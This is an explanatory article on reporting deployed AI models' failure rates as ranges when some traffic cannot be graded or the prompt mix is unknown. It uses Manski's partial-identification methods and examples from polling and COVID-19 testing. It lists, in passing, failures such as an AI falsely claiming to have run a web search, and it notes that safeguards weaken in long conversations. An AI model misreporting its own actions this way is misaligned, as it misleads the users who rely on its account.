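# Reporting AI failure rates as ranges when the mix of user prompts is partly unknown

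## What a failure rate in use is, and why part of it cannot be observed

The failure rate of a deployed AI model is the share of its responses in actual use that count as failures under a stated definition. The models discussed here are language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A failure might be an invented reference, a recipe for a weapon or a false claim to have run a web search. The definition must be explicit enough for a person or another model to apply it when grading a response. Developers publish failure rates to help judge whether a model is fit for release. They usually give a single figure for each kind of failure, but they can examine only some of the conversations that the figure covers. Partial identification, a method that econometricians have developed systematically since the 1990s, is used to find every value of the rate that is consistent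 with the data and stated assumptions.

### An average over the prompt mix

An exact definition starts with a single prompt, which here means the user's latest message and the conversation before it. The earlier conversation is included because it affects the response. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so that the model may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent but respond less safely many messages later.

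Even with the history fixed, a model can respond well to a prompt once and fail the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested a small Gemma model from Google by repeatedly giving it the same prompts. About 5.5% of responses failed at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice, and about 7.6% failed at temperature 1. So each prompt has a chance of failure, which need not be zero or one.

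Write p(h) for the chance that the model fails on prompt h, and D(h) for the proportion of prompts in use that are h. Then

failure rate = Σ D(h) · p(h), summed over all prompts h.

D is the prompt mix, the proportions in which different prompts, with their histories, reach the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), sets up the problem in much the same way. It gives many of its rates per 100,000 messages, which is convenient for rare events (20 per 100,000 is 0.02%).

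Nobody can list every prompt, so analysts sort prompts into categories. If each category makes up a share w of the traffic and the model fails on a fraction f of the prompts in it, the overall failure rate is the sum of w · f over the categories. This is the same average, taken over categories instead of individual prompts. But each f depends on the mix of prompts inside its category. The failure rate on medical questions, for example, depends on which medical questions users ask.

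Suppose there are two categories, ordinary prompts and prompts from people in a crisis. Model A fails on 10 in 100,000 ordinary prompts and on 1,000 in 100,000 crisis prompts. If crisis prompts are 1% of the traffic, its failure rate is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.9 per 100,000. If they are 5%, the rate is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59.5 per 100,000, about three times as high, even though the model is the same. A second model, Model B, fails on 25 in 100,000 ordinary prompts and on 300 in 100,000 crisis prompts.

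| Share of crisis prompts | Model A, failures per 100,000 | Model B, failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.9 | 27.8 |
| 2.1% | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| 5% | 59.5 | 38.8 |

Model A has the lower failure rate when crisis prompts make up less than about 2.1% of traffic, and the higher rate when they make up more. Even an auditor who knew all four category rates exactly could not say which model fails less often in use without knowing which side of that threshold the traffic falls on.

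A test set also has a prompt mix. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) averages the failure rates of 90 prompts, weighting each equally, and multiplies the average by a volume of queries to get an expected number of incidents. This calculation is sound if users send those kinds of prompts in equal proportions, but there is little reason to expect that they do. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) explicitly distinguishes the distribution of queries in an evaluation from the distribution in deployment.

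The stress-testing study also shows how much a failure rate depends on the definition of failure. At temperature 0, OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its responses. Gemma produced almost none, but it failed to refuse in 14.14%, noticeably more often than GPT-OSS. The comparison between the two models therefore depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure, which data about users cannot settle.

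### Messages, conversations and users

Failure rates also depend on what one counts, such as users or messages. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week and about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The rate per user was about seven times the rate per message. These figures measure signs in users, not failures of the model, but failure rates can differ in the same way.

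A failure rate per message does not determine the rate per conversation or per user. Suppose the model gives one response to each message, fails on 20 of every 100,000 messages, and gives exactly ten responses in each conversation. If every failure falls in a different conversation, 200 in 100,000 conversations contain a failure. If failures cluster completely, so that all ten responses fail in any conversation with a failure, only 20 in 100,000 do. If each user has ten such conversations a week, the number of users who meet a failure that week could be anywhere from 20 to 2,000 in 100,000. Someone who knows only the message rate cannot tell whether a few people got many bad answers or many people got one each.

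Some people use AI much more than others, so the failure rate also depends on whether it is averaged over messages or over users. A person who sends 500 messages a week counts 500 times in an average over messages but only once in an average over users. If safeguards do weaken in long exchanges, the message average gives a lot of weight to the conversations where they are weakest.

Some failures are also hard to see in a single message. The evaluation project *MonitrLLM* (2026) counted whole conversations and found a failure in 45 of 194, or 23.1%. The researchers could identify most of these only by reading the transcript alongside the user's own note on the outcome, since a response could look plausible and still miss what the user wanted. The gap between 23.1% and a rate of 20 per 100,000 messages does not mean that one model is a thousand times worse than another, because the unit, the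 definition of failure and the users all differ.

### Why traffic goes unseen

Seen traffic consists of the messages whose responses someone can sample and grade, and the rest is unseen. Stored conversations can be unseen too, because a company may keep a conversation for one purpose without being free to use it for another. But nobody can grade a response later if it wasn't kept, so the developers' retention terms are the natural place to start.

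Individual users can withhold their conversations. Users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex can opt out of having new conversations train OpenAI's models, but if they then rate a response with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. These rated conversations are unlikely to be typical, because people tend to rate answers that pleased or annoyed them. Anthropic gives its consumer users the same choice. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if users agree, the company may keep their chats in de-identified form for up to five years. It does not use "incognito" chats to improve Claude, whatever the user's setting. ChatGPT's equivalent is the temporary chat. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes but does not use it to improve models unless the user saves it as a regular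 chat.

Most of these rules concern training rather than grading responses to count failures, but developers may treat the two alike. When Williams and colleagues estimated failure rates by replaying old conversations through a new model, they left out users who had opted out, temporary chats, and business and API traffic.

Business traffic comes under separate contracts. Much of it arrives through an API, which lets other companies' software send prompts to a model. As of November 2026, OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, and by default it keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content excluded from those logs. Under the strictest arrangement, zero data retention, OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request, and its staff cannot review them, according to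 its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Narrow exceptions include images flagged as possible child abuse material.

According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not retain the content of API conversations by default, except for features that need storage, but it requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Covered Models* attributes this requirement to the fact that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Coverage still has gaps, because Anthropic has offered eligible customers a temporary zero-retention option for the Fable models. The company may also keep conversations that its automated systems flag for up to two years, regardless of the contract. Flagged conversations are useful for investigating abuse but are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate, because a classifier selected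 them for looking dangerous.

A customer may use a model through a cloud company instead of directly through the developer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a setting for models on its Bedrock service. Under this setting, AWS does not write requests or responses to durable storage or share them with the model's developer.

Failure rates in use are harder to observe for open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. Developers can usually at least count the requests they bill for on hosted models, but they receive no prompts, responses or message counts from private copies, so the size of the unseen share is also unknown.

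Finally, some traffic cannot be observed because it does not exist yet. Before release, this is true of all of a candidate model's public traffic, and a more permissive privacy contract would not help. The decision to release a model concerns people who have not used it, and their prompts may differ from past ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) mentions product changes, new tools, world events and seasonal shifts as reasons why old conversations may be a poor guide.

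### Missing grades and missing shares

These obstacles leave an analyst ignorant of two different things. One is the outcome of responses that nobody can grade. If seen traffic is a share s of the total, then

failure rate = s × (rate in seen traffic) + (1 − s) × (rate in unseen traffic).

A developer might know that s is 70% and that seen traffic fails at 20 per 100,000, but not know the failure rate for the other 30% because they have no graded responses from it.

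In other cases the shares are unknown. A developer can write or buy test prompts in every category it cares about and measure how often the model fails in each, without reading any customer's messages. It then knows the failure rate for each category but not how often each category comes up in use. The auditor comparing Models A and B was in this situation, with both columns of the table but no way to tell which row applied.

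Missing failure rates and missing shares call for different mathematics. A missing failure rate could in principle be anything from zero to 100%, whereas missing shares can only move the overall rate between the lowest and the highest category rate. Real deployments often have both gaps. For example, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing for zero-retention customers in August 2026. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but none of the conversation. OpenAI could learn a little from such alerts about how common certain kinds of misuse are, but its graders would have nothing to read.

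### Sampling error and identification

Only part of this uncertainty comes from a shortage of data. Suppose a developer grades 100,000 messages drawn at random from seen traffic and finds 20 failures. Another draw would probably have given a slightly different count, and a 95% confidence interval accounts for this variation. If the developer drew many fresh samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Here the interval runs from about 12 to 31 failures per 100,000 messages, if the messages are independent of one another. With 200 failures in a million messages, it narrows to about 17 to 23 per 100,000. With 20,000 failures in 100 million, it is 19.7 to 20.3, which settles the rate in seen traffic for most purposes.

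This grading provides no information about the 30% of traffic that nobody can see. Collecting a thousand times as many messages would not help, because the developer would still be unable to grade the same share of them. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, uses missing outcomes like these as his simple example of an identification problem, a limit on what one can learn that persists however large the sample grows. He traces the distinction between identification problems and sampling variability to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who formalised it in 1949. Koopmans supposed that the analyst already knows the probability distribution of the observations exactly, as if from an infinite sample. Any doubt that remains under this supposition is a problem of identification, and the rest comes from what he called "the variability of finite samples".

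In the example, the device gives the developer the exact rate in seen traffic, 20 per 100,000, and the exact size of the unseen share. It does not narrow down the rate in unseen traffic. More data of the same kind will not reveal that rate, though better data or a further assumption might. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, likewise conclude that for AI systems that judge people, such as hiring tools, more observations of the same kind cannot decide between two accounts that agree on everything observable.

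Manski writes that for much of the twentieth century, researchers treated identification as all or nothing, meaning that the data and assumptions either determined a single value for a quantity or did not. When they did not, researchers usually added assumptions until they did. Partial identification covers the cases in between, where the evidence rules out some values but leaves more than one possible.

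A point estimate is a single number given as the best estimate of a quantity, such as "Model A fails 20 times per 100,000 messages." A confidence interval is a range that allows for chance variation in a finite sample, such as "between 12 and 31 per 100,000, from 20 failures in 100,000 graded messages." An identified range is the set of values that the stated assumptions and even unlimited data of the same kind would leave possible, such as "between 19.9 and 59.5 per 100,000, if crisis prompts make up 1% to 5% of traffic." The ends of an identified range are its bounds. A bound is sharp if tightening it would require more data or a further assumption. Here, 19.9 is sharp because a crisis share of exactly 1% is consistent with everything the analyst knows.

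Confidence intervals and identified ranges are easy to confuse because they look alike on the page. A developer who grades a million seen messages and reports a failure rate for all traffic of 20 per 100,000, with a confidence interval from 17 to 23, has assumed that unseen traffic fails at the same rate as seen traffic. Statisticians call this assumption missing at random. If it is false, the true rate may lie well outside the interval, and grading another million seen messages will narrow the interval without correcting the error.

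## The range when some traffic is never seen, and the assumptions that narrow it

Even a developer who assumes nothing about unseen traffic can put limits on the overall failure rate. Suppose the developer knows exactly what share of traffic it can see, s, and the failure rate in that traffic, p, so that sampling error plays no part. Call the failure rate in unseen traffic u. As before, the overall rate is the weighted average of the two (the law of total probability):

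overall failure rate = s · p + (1 − s) · u.

Only u is unknown, and because it is a proportion it must lie between 0 and 1. Substituting those two extremes gives the no-assumption bound:

s · p ≤ overall failure rate ≤ s · p + (1 − s).

Manski dates formal work on partial identification to his 1989 paper, which derived bounds of this kind for data with missing outcomes.

Suppose a developer can see 80% of traffic, and the model fails on 40 of every 100,000 messages in that traffic. Out of every 100,000 messages overall, the developer sees 80,000, and the model fails on 32 of them. The 20,000 unseen messages could contain anywhere from 0 to 20,000 failures, so the overall failure rate is between 32 and 20,032 per 100,000.

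Analysts can reach the same answer by marking every unseen response as a success and then marking every one as a failure. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) used this approach to judge other ways of matching papers to reviewers. It replaced missing scores, such as reviewers' self-rated expertise, with the lowest possible value and then with the highest.

The bound is sharp, because every value between its ends is consistent with what the developer knows. For example, the overall rate would be 10,032 if unseen traffic failed half the time, and nothing in the seen traffic rules that out. The range doesn't indicate which values are more likely. It includes 20,032 as well as 40, though hardly anyone would expect a rate as high as 20,032.

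The width of the range is 1 − s, the unseen share, no matter how many messages are graded. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies the same bound to election polls, where the unseen share is very large. For one national poll in the summer of 2024, the New York Times and Siena College called more than 113,000 voters and got answers from 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among those who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump. The pollsters reported a margin of sampling error of 2.8 percentage points. With no assumption about the people who didn't respond, Trump's share could have been anything from about 0.7% to 99.4%.

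### Why the upper end is so high

When failures are rare, the top of the range depends almost entirely on the unseen share. If the developer improved the model so that seen traffic failed 4 times per 100,000 instead of 40, the range would go from 32–20,032 to about 3–20,003 per 100,000. At the original rate of 40, the developer would have to see about 99.94% of all messages to bring the top below 100 per 100,000 without assuming anything about unseen traffic. The range is much more informative when failures are common. If the model failed on 40% of seen messages, the overall rate would be between 32% and 52%.

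The lower end of the range is useful even for rare failures. It counts only failures that graders have found, so assumptions about unseen traffic cannot lower it. If a regulator allowed at most 30 failures per 100,000 messages, the developer in the example would already be over the limit.

Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the range as a single estimate for a pollster who knows nothing about the people who didn't respond, because with a very large sample it has the smallest possible worst-case error. In a two-candidate race the midpoint is close to 50%, which is a sensible guess. A developer who needs a single figure usually knows something about the unseen traffic, so the recommendation usually doesn't apply. In the running example the midpoint is 10,032 per 100,000, or about one response in ten, and few people would believe that of a model that fails on 40 in 100,000 messages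 in the traffic that has been checked.

The bound also depends on knowing s. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, points out that an experiment on a known fraction of a population limits what can be true of the whole, even if the results don't carry over to the rest. If the developer knows only that it sees between 70% and 90% of traffic, it has to use 70% to calculate both ends of the range, which becomes 28 to 30,028. For an open-weight model, where nobody counts the messages sent to private copies, s could be close to zero and the range could cover nearly everything from 0 to 100%.

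### Assumptions about unseen traffic

To narrow the range, the developer has to bound u, the failure rate in unseen traffic. In the running example, the overall rate is 32 + 0.2u, with both rates per 100,000, so every 5 additional failures per 100,000 in unseen traffic add 1 per 100,000 to the overall rate. The table adds assumptions one at a time, and anyone who accepts one must also accept those above it.

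| Assumption about unseen traffic | Unseen rate, per 100,000 | Overall rate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100,000 | 32 to 20,032 |
| Fails no more often than the model does on a deliberately hard test set | 0 to 2,000 | 32 to 432 |
| Fails at most 5 times as often as seen traffic | 0 to 200 | 32 to 72 |
| Fails at most 5 times as often as seen traffic, and at least as often | 40 to 200 | 40 to 72 |
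| Fails exactly as often as seen traffic (missing at random) | 40 | 40 |

Most of the narrowing comes from the hard test set. The developer collects prompts chosen to make the model fail, measures a failure rate of 2,000 per 100,000 on them, and assumes that no traffic in use has a higher failure rate. This cuts the top of the range from 20,032 to 432 per 100,000, while still allowing unseen traffic to fail at 50 times the rate of seen traffic.

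The assumption is reliable only if the test set is at least as hard as the unseen traffic. A set of short, hostile questions would be a poor guide to unseen traffic made up of hours-long coding sessions. The developer could ask customers with zero-retention contracts to contribute some of their hardest prompts. It could also check the cap against the traffic it does see. If any large group of seen users had a failure rate above 2,000, the test set would not be hard enough.

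The cap only has to hold for unseen traffic on average, so some prompts may fail far more often. But a few bad sources can push the average above the cap. If one customer's software was set up so badly that every response failed, and that customer sent more than 2% of unseen messages, the average would be above 2,000 even if no other responses failed.

To justify a cap of five times the seen rate, the developer needs evidence about how much failure rates vary between groups of users. It could divide seen traffic by product, language and conversation length and compare the groups. If the worst large group failed at 120 per 100,000, three times the average, a cap of five times would leave some room for unseen groups to be worse. However, the comparison covers only users whose conversations the developer is free to read, and they may all differ in some way from users who opted out.

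Traffic that has moved from unseen to seen would be better evidence. When a customer gives up a zero-retention contract, the developer can compare that customer's failure rate with the rate in the traffic it could already see. If a handful of such customers had failure rates between one and two times the seen rate, a cap of five times that rate would look cautious. The cap would still be a judgement, because customers who give up strict privacy terms may differ from those who keep them.

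Assuming that unseen traffic fails at least as often as seen traffic raises the bottom of the range from 32 to 40 and leaves the top unchanged. One argument for this assumption is that people hide the conversations in which models are most likely to go wrong, such as those about illness or a personal crisis. But the opposite is also easy to argue, because much business traffic may consist of one simple task repeated millions of times, such as sorting invoices, and the seen sample may contain too many conversations that users complained about. If unseen traffic fails no more often than seen traffic, the range is 32 to 40 instead. A developer who makes either assumption should explain why people or companies keep their traffic private and how that reason relates to failure.

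Missing at random holds by design only if chance alone determines which messages the developer can see. This might be roughly true of messages lost in a brief logging fault. When users choose privacy settings or companies negotiate contracts, the developer needs some other reason to believe that messages are missing at random.

### How bad unseen traffic would have to be

People who cannot agree on a cap can work backwards from the decision instead. Suppose the company considers an overall failure rate above 100 per 100,000 unacceptable. The rate passes that limit only if

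32 + 0.2u > 100, which means u > 340.

For the overall failure rate to exceed the limit, the rate in unseen traffic would have to be more than 340 per 100,000, or 8.5 times the rate in seen traffic. For a limit T, the break-even rate in unseen traffic is (T − s · p) / (1 − s), where s is the share of traffic that is seen and p is the failure rate in that share.

This calculation requires no assumption about u. If one colleague thinks unseen traffic might be three times as bad as seen traffic and another thinks it might be seven times, they would give different ranges but could still agree that the overall rate is below 100. Someone who trusts only the hard-test cap of 2,000 cannot agree, because that cap is well above 340.

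Translating the break-even rate into a mix of prompts can help. If most unseen messages fail at the ordinary rate of 40 and the rest are as hard as the test set, the unseen rate reaches 340 when about 15% of unseen messages, or about 3% of all traffic, are that hard. A product manager may have little idea whether the unseen rate could be 8.5 times the ordinary rate, but a fairly good idea whether 15% of business customers' messages could be that difficult.

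The break-even multiple depends heavily on the share of traffic seen. If 95% is seen, unseen messages would have to fail at 1,240 per 100,000, or 31 times the seen rate, for the overall rate to reach 100 per 100,000. If only half is seen, they would have to fail at 160 per 100,000, or four times the seen rate. A statement that "unseen traffic would have to be far worse" therefore needs to include both the multiple and the seen share.

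### Combining several ranges

An analyst with more than one range for the same quantity can keep only the values that lie in all of them. Econometricians call the result an intersection bound. Manski gives an example with three clinicians whose patients' outcomes are partly unknown. The probability of survival is between 0.4 and 0.7 for the first clinician's patients, between 0.2 and 0.6 for the second's, and between 0.5 and 1 for the third's. If the true probability is the same for all three groups, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6.

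The narrowest of the three ranges, 0.4 to 0.7, doesn't affect the answer. The lower limit of 0.5 comes from the widest range, and the upper limit of 0.6 comes from the range of 0.2 to 0.6. Analysts shouldn't discard a wide range merely because they have a narrower one, because the answer depends on where each range's ends fall.

Failure rates work the same way. Suppose the running example, with the cap of five times the seen rate, describes one country. The range there is 32 to 72 failures per 100,000. In a second country, the developer sees only half the traffic, which fails at 100 per 100,000, so the same cap gives a range of 50 to 300. If the overall failure rate is the same in both countries, it must lie in both ranges, which means it is between 50 and 72. The second country's data raise the lower end from 32 to 50, even though they are poorer than the first country's.

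The assumption of equal rates is strong because the prompt mix may differ between countries, and the data sometimes contradict it. If the developer saw 80% of traffic in the second country, and that traffic still failed at 100 per 100,000, the range there would be 80 to 180, which doesn't overlap with 32 to 72. Either the two countries have different failure rates or the cap is false in at least one of them.

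Two ranges for the same traffic can be combined without assuming equal rates. If a developer gets a range of 32 to 72 for a month's messages, and an outside auditor with different evidence gets 45 to 90 for the same messages, the rate must be between 45 and 72, provided both sets of assumptions hold.

### The dispute over missing at random

Each step down the table of assumptions gives a narrower answer but requires the reader to believe more. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, calls this the law of decreasing credibility, meaning that conclusions become less believable as the analyst assumes more. In the table this is almost a matter of logic, because missing at random implies every assumption above it, so nobody can consistently be more confident in it than in a cap of five times the seen rate. The law does not establish how much confidence an assumption deserves,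 and Manski accepts that credibility is subjective and that analysts may never agree about it.

Missing at random is still a standard assumption. Government agencies usually handle missing survey answers with weights and imputed values that rely on it, according to *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse* (Manski, 2016). They generally apply it within groups. For example, if young people respond less often than old people, statisticians give each young respondent more weight, assuming only that young people who respond are like those who don't.

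A developer could do the same with conversation length, which it might know even for messages it cannot read. Suppose 90% of seen messages come from short conversations, which fail at 20 per 100,000, and 10% come from long ones, which fail at 220. The average is 40, as before. If half of unseen messages come from long conversations, and each kind fails as often as it does in seen traffic, the unseen rate is 120 and the overall rate is 56. Treating all unseen traffic like all seen traffic would have given 40, which is too low.

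This correction accounts only for conversation length. If people hide long conversations because the topics are sensitive, and those conversations fail at 400 instead of 220, the overall rate is 74. Dominitz and Manski quote a review of polling that makes the same distinction. Weighting can correct for differences in response rates between groups, but not for differences between respondents and nonrespondents within a group, unless analysts know what causes those differences and how common the causes are in the population.

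Missing at random can reasonably be defended as an approximation. When the developer sees 80% of traffic, the assumption can be quite wrong without changing the overall rate much. If unseen traffic fails twice as often as seen traffic, the true overall rate is 48, not 40. A developer with good information about several categories might come closer. Polls also rely on weighting despite tiny response rates, and no major candidate in a modern presidential election has received anywhere near 0.7% or 99.4% of the vote.

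Election results regularly show pollsters how far off their assumptions were, yet the review that Dominitz and Manski cite found that polling errors have always been substantially larger than the stated margins. AI developers have no such check on their assumptions about messages that a company deletes unread. Horowitz and Manski (1995) note that, with special exceptions, identifying a population figure from a survey with missing answers requires untestable assumptions about those answers. An analyst can therefore promise to keep an assumption until someone proves it wrong, knowing that nobody can. Manski notes that analysts often do this, and that critics can question the assumption's credibility but not the logic of keeping it.

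Neither missing at random nor a cap of five times the seen rate can be tested without access to unseen traffic, but the cap is much easier to satisfy. It holds for any unseen rate up to 200, while missing at random holds exactly for only one value.

Researchers occasionally learn the truth about the missing cases. William Cochran's 1977 textbook *Sampling Techniques* gives an example, and the teaching notes *Effects of Nonresponse* reproduce it. In 1946, researchers sent a questionnaire in three mailings to 3,116 fruit growers in North Carolina. They already knew how many trees each grower owned.

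| Growers | Number | Average number of trees |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the first mailing | 300 | 456 |
| Answered the second | 543 | 382 |
| Answered the third | 434 | 340 |
| Never answered | 1,839 | 290 |
| All growers | 3,116 | 329 |

Someone who stopped after the first mailing and assumed that the missing growers were like those who had replied would have overestimated the average by almost 40%. Pooling all three mailings gives 385 trees, which is still 17% too high. But the averages fell with each mailing, which suggested that growers who never answered had smaller orchards than those who answered last. An analyst who assumed only that the growers who never answered averaged at most 340 trees, with zero as the lowest possible average, would have put the overall average between about 158 and 358. That range includes the true average of 329 but excludes the 385 obtained by assuming missing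 at random.

Developers could look for a similar trend. If the failure rate in seen traffic rises each time a change in contracts or settings lets them see more traffic, the traffic they still can't see probably has an even higher failure rate. Such a trend is some evidence for a lower bound on the unseen rate. But one case about fruit trees doesn't show how often such trends are reliable, and a trend could reverse among the most private customers.

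Analysts can also apply the missing-at-random assumption to only some of the missing cases. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this for HIV tests in Malawi. It treats results as missing at random if they were lost through careless data collection or if the person moved away during the survey, and makes no assumption about results missing for other reasons. The bounds narrow in proportion to the share of cases treated as missing at random. The assumption seems safe for careless data collection but less so for people who moved, because they may differ from those who stayed in ways related to infection.

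Suppose a logging fault lost a quarter of the unseen traffic in the running example, or 5% of all messages, for reasons unrelated to their content. The developer can assume those messages fail at the seen rate of 40 per 100,000. That leaves 15% of traffic with an unknown failure rate, so the range becomes 34 to 15,034 per 100,000. If the rate for that 15% is capped at five times the seen rate, the range is 34 to 64, compared with 32 to 72 when the cap is used without the logging-fault assumption.

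### Whether the ranges are too wide to use

Cochran knew that missing answers could be badly misleading. In 1954, he, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested calculating the largest error that nonresponse could cause in a survey, but by 1977, according to Manski, Cochran thought the resulting figures were too large to be useful. Dominitz and Manski say nobody followed up the 1954 work. Partial identification has since become common in econometrics, but Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, finds it almost absent from clinical research in medical journals.

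For rare failures, Cochran's complaint about the no-assumption bound is largely justified. A developer who learns that its failure rate is between 32 and 20,032 per 100,000 can do little with the upper figure. But the width comes from the missing data, and reporting 40 alone would tell the developer no more about the 20% of traffic it cannot see. Manski responds to people who want narrower answers by starting from the wide range and showing how much each further assumption narrows it. In the running example, the hard-test cap removes 98% of the width. If a reader rejects the cap, the developer at least knows which claim needs evidence.

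Even a wide range can exclude figures that people are using. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) estimates the proportion of people in Illinois, New York and Italy who had been infected by 6 April 2020. Health authorities had tested about 0.5% of the population in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy. With no assumption about untested people, the range for each place would have been more than 98 percentage points wide.

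Manski and Molinari then made two main assumptions. First, they assumed that every positive test result was correct and that between 10% and 40% of people with negative results were infected. Second, they assumed that untested people were infected no more often than tested people, because authorities mostly tested those who had symptoms or had been near a known case.

In New York, 40.8% of tests were positive. If 40% of the people who tested negative were infected, then 64.5% of all tested people were infected, and under the second assumption the rate among untested people could be no higher than that. At the other extreme, if no untested person was infected and only 10% of the negative results were wrong, then 0.8% of the population was infected. The results for the three places were as follows.

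| Place | Population tested | Tests that were positive | Range for the infection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.5% | 19.5% | 0.1% to 51.7% |
| New York | 1.7% | 40.8% | 0.8% to 64.5% |
| Italy | 1.2% | 18.4% | 0.3% to 51.0% |

These ranges are wide, but they were enough to show that the death rate among confirmed cases in Italy overstated how deadly the virus was. According to the official counts, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died. Manski and Molinari divided deaths by the possible numbers of infections and found that between 0.1% and 8.6% of all infected people had died by that date.

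Manski and Molinari declined to narrow the ranges further because they saw no credible assumption that would do it. They did show the effect of accepting a guess by Anthony Fauci, then head of the US infectious disease institute, that 25% to 50% of infected people had no symptoms. Doing so raised New York's lower figure from 0.8% to 1.1% and left the upper one unchanged. More testing of the same kind didn't help much either. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2020) gives New York's range by 24 April as 1.7% to 61.8%.

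Other economists made stronger assumptions and got single figures. NBER's *What Can We Learn about COVID-19 Infection Rates and Infection Fatality Rates* (2020) describes how Hortaçsu, Liu and Schwieg used travel patterns to estimate that tests had confirmed only 4% of US infections by 13 March. They warned that their results were very sensitive to their assumptions. In *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data* (2024), Benatia, Godefroy and Lewis looked at how the proportion of positive tests changed as states tested more people, and extended that pattern to untested people. They estimated 12 infections for every identified case in the first wave, which agreed with antibody surveys.

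If the national ratio of 12 to 1 held in New York, about 8% of people there had been infected by 6 April. That is well inside Manski and Molinari's range but far below its top of 64.5%, so a planner who prepared for the top figure would have greatly overestimated infections. This is the strongest argument for reporting a single figure. But the 8% estimate is credible largely because of the antibody surveys, which planners did not have in early April 2020, and they could not tell which of several competing estimates would prove accurate.

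Manski and Molinari urged governments to test people at random, which would have greatly reduced the uncertainty about the untested population. A developer could do something similar by asking customers to grade a random sample of their own messages and report only the number of failures. Suppose customers who send three-quarters of the unseen traffic in the running example agreed, and their messages failed at a rate of 60 per 100,000. The developer would then have a failure rate for 95% of all traffic. With the cap of five times the original seen rate on the last 5%, the range would shrink from 32–72 to 41–51 per 100,000. Without any cap, the upper end would still be 5,041.

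## The range when failure rates are known by category but the prompt mix is not

A developer may know the failure rate fᵢ for each category i but not that category's share of traffic, wᵢ. The overall failure rate is still Σ wᵢ · fᵢ, so its range depends on what the developer knows about the shares. The table shows exact failure rates per 100,000 messages for two invented models, along with what the developer knows about the shares. Adversarial prompts are prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards.

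| Category | Share of traffic | Model C | Model D | C minus D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | At least 50% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Coding | No separate limit | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Health | 5% to 15% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Adversarial | At most 1% | 2,000 | 2,400 | −400 |

If nothing is known about each category's share of prompts, Model C's failure rate could be anywhere from its lowest category rate to its highest, or 5 to 2,000 per 100,000. This range is far narrower than the no-assumption bound for ungraded traffic, but the rate would reach either end only if all users' prompts fell in the same category.

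The range has width only because failure rates differ between categories. If a model failed equally often in every category, the prompt mix would not matter. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) found that the effect of the mix varies a good deal between benchmarks. The study grouped the questions in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks by how similarly a model responded to them, then removed questions from over-represented groups. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which covers medical research, often by more than chance would explain.

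### Limits on the shares

Developers usually know something about the shares. Billing records may show how much traffic comes through a coding product, for example, even where nobody can read the messages. To find the top of Model C's range under the limits in the table, first give each category its minimum, which is 50% for general chat and 5% for health. Then hand out the other 45% of traffic, starting with the category that fails most often. Adversarial prompts take 1%, health takes another 10%, and coding takes the last 34%:

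0.50 × 5 + 0.34 × 20 + 0.15 × 100 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 44.3.

For the bottom, the whole 45% goes to general chat, the category that fails least:

0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 9.75.

So Model C fails between 9.75 and 44.3 times per 100,000 messages. Each end of this range is the failure rate for a mix that the limits allow. Every value in between is also possible, because one mix can change gradually into the other without breaking a limit.

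This is a small linear programme, which means maximising or minimising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The shortcut of filling categories in order works when each category has its own limits. Limits that link two categories need more care, but standard software can handle hundreds of them. Suppose the developer also knew that coding messages are at least twice as common as health messages. The mix with the lowest failure rate has 5% health messages, so it would then need 10% coding messages, and the bottom of the range would rise from 9.75 to 11.25. The top would not change, because the mix that produces it already has more than twice as much coding as health.

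By this calculation, the share most worth measuring is that of adversarial prompts. At the top of the range, they are 1% of traffic and cause 20 of the 44.3 failures per 100,000. Each additional 0.1 percentage points would displace coding prompts and add about 2 failures per 100,000, so a cap of 2% would raise the top to 64.1. Evidence that adversarial prompts are at most 0.5% of traffic would lower it to 34.4. Learning that coding is exactly 25% of traffic would have much less effect, giving a range of 13.5 to 42.95.

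### Comparing two models on the same mix

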